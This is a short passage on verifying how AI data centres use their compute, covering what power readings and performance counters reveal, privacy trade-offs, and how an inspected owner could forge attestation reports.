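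Such oversight needn't expose individual prompts. Training a large model takes weeks, so hourly power readings could show it, while the hospital answer occupies a GPU for about eight seconds, or 0.2% of an hour. Finer measurements carry more risk. Gloria Z notes that performance counters could help inspectors compare the work declared with the work actually done, but that researchers have also used them to extract secrets from TEEs. Some privacy defences would also hinder inspectors. For example, a data centre that ran dummy work to keep its power use constant would hide secret training as well as prompts.

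Inspectors face a more dangerous adversary than most users do, because the company or government under inspection owns the building and may be willing to attach circuit boards to the memory bus and forge attestation reports. Gloria Z doubts that countries would rely on a few chip makers to create and guard the keys that sign those reports. Anyone who can certify such a key could produce a valid report for software that never ran.
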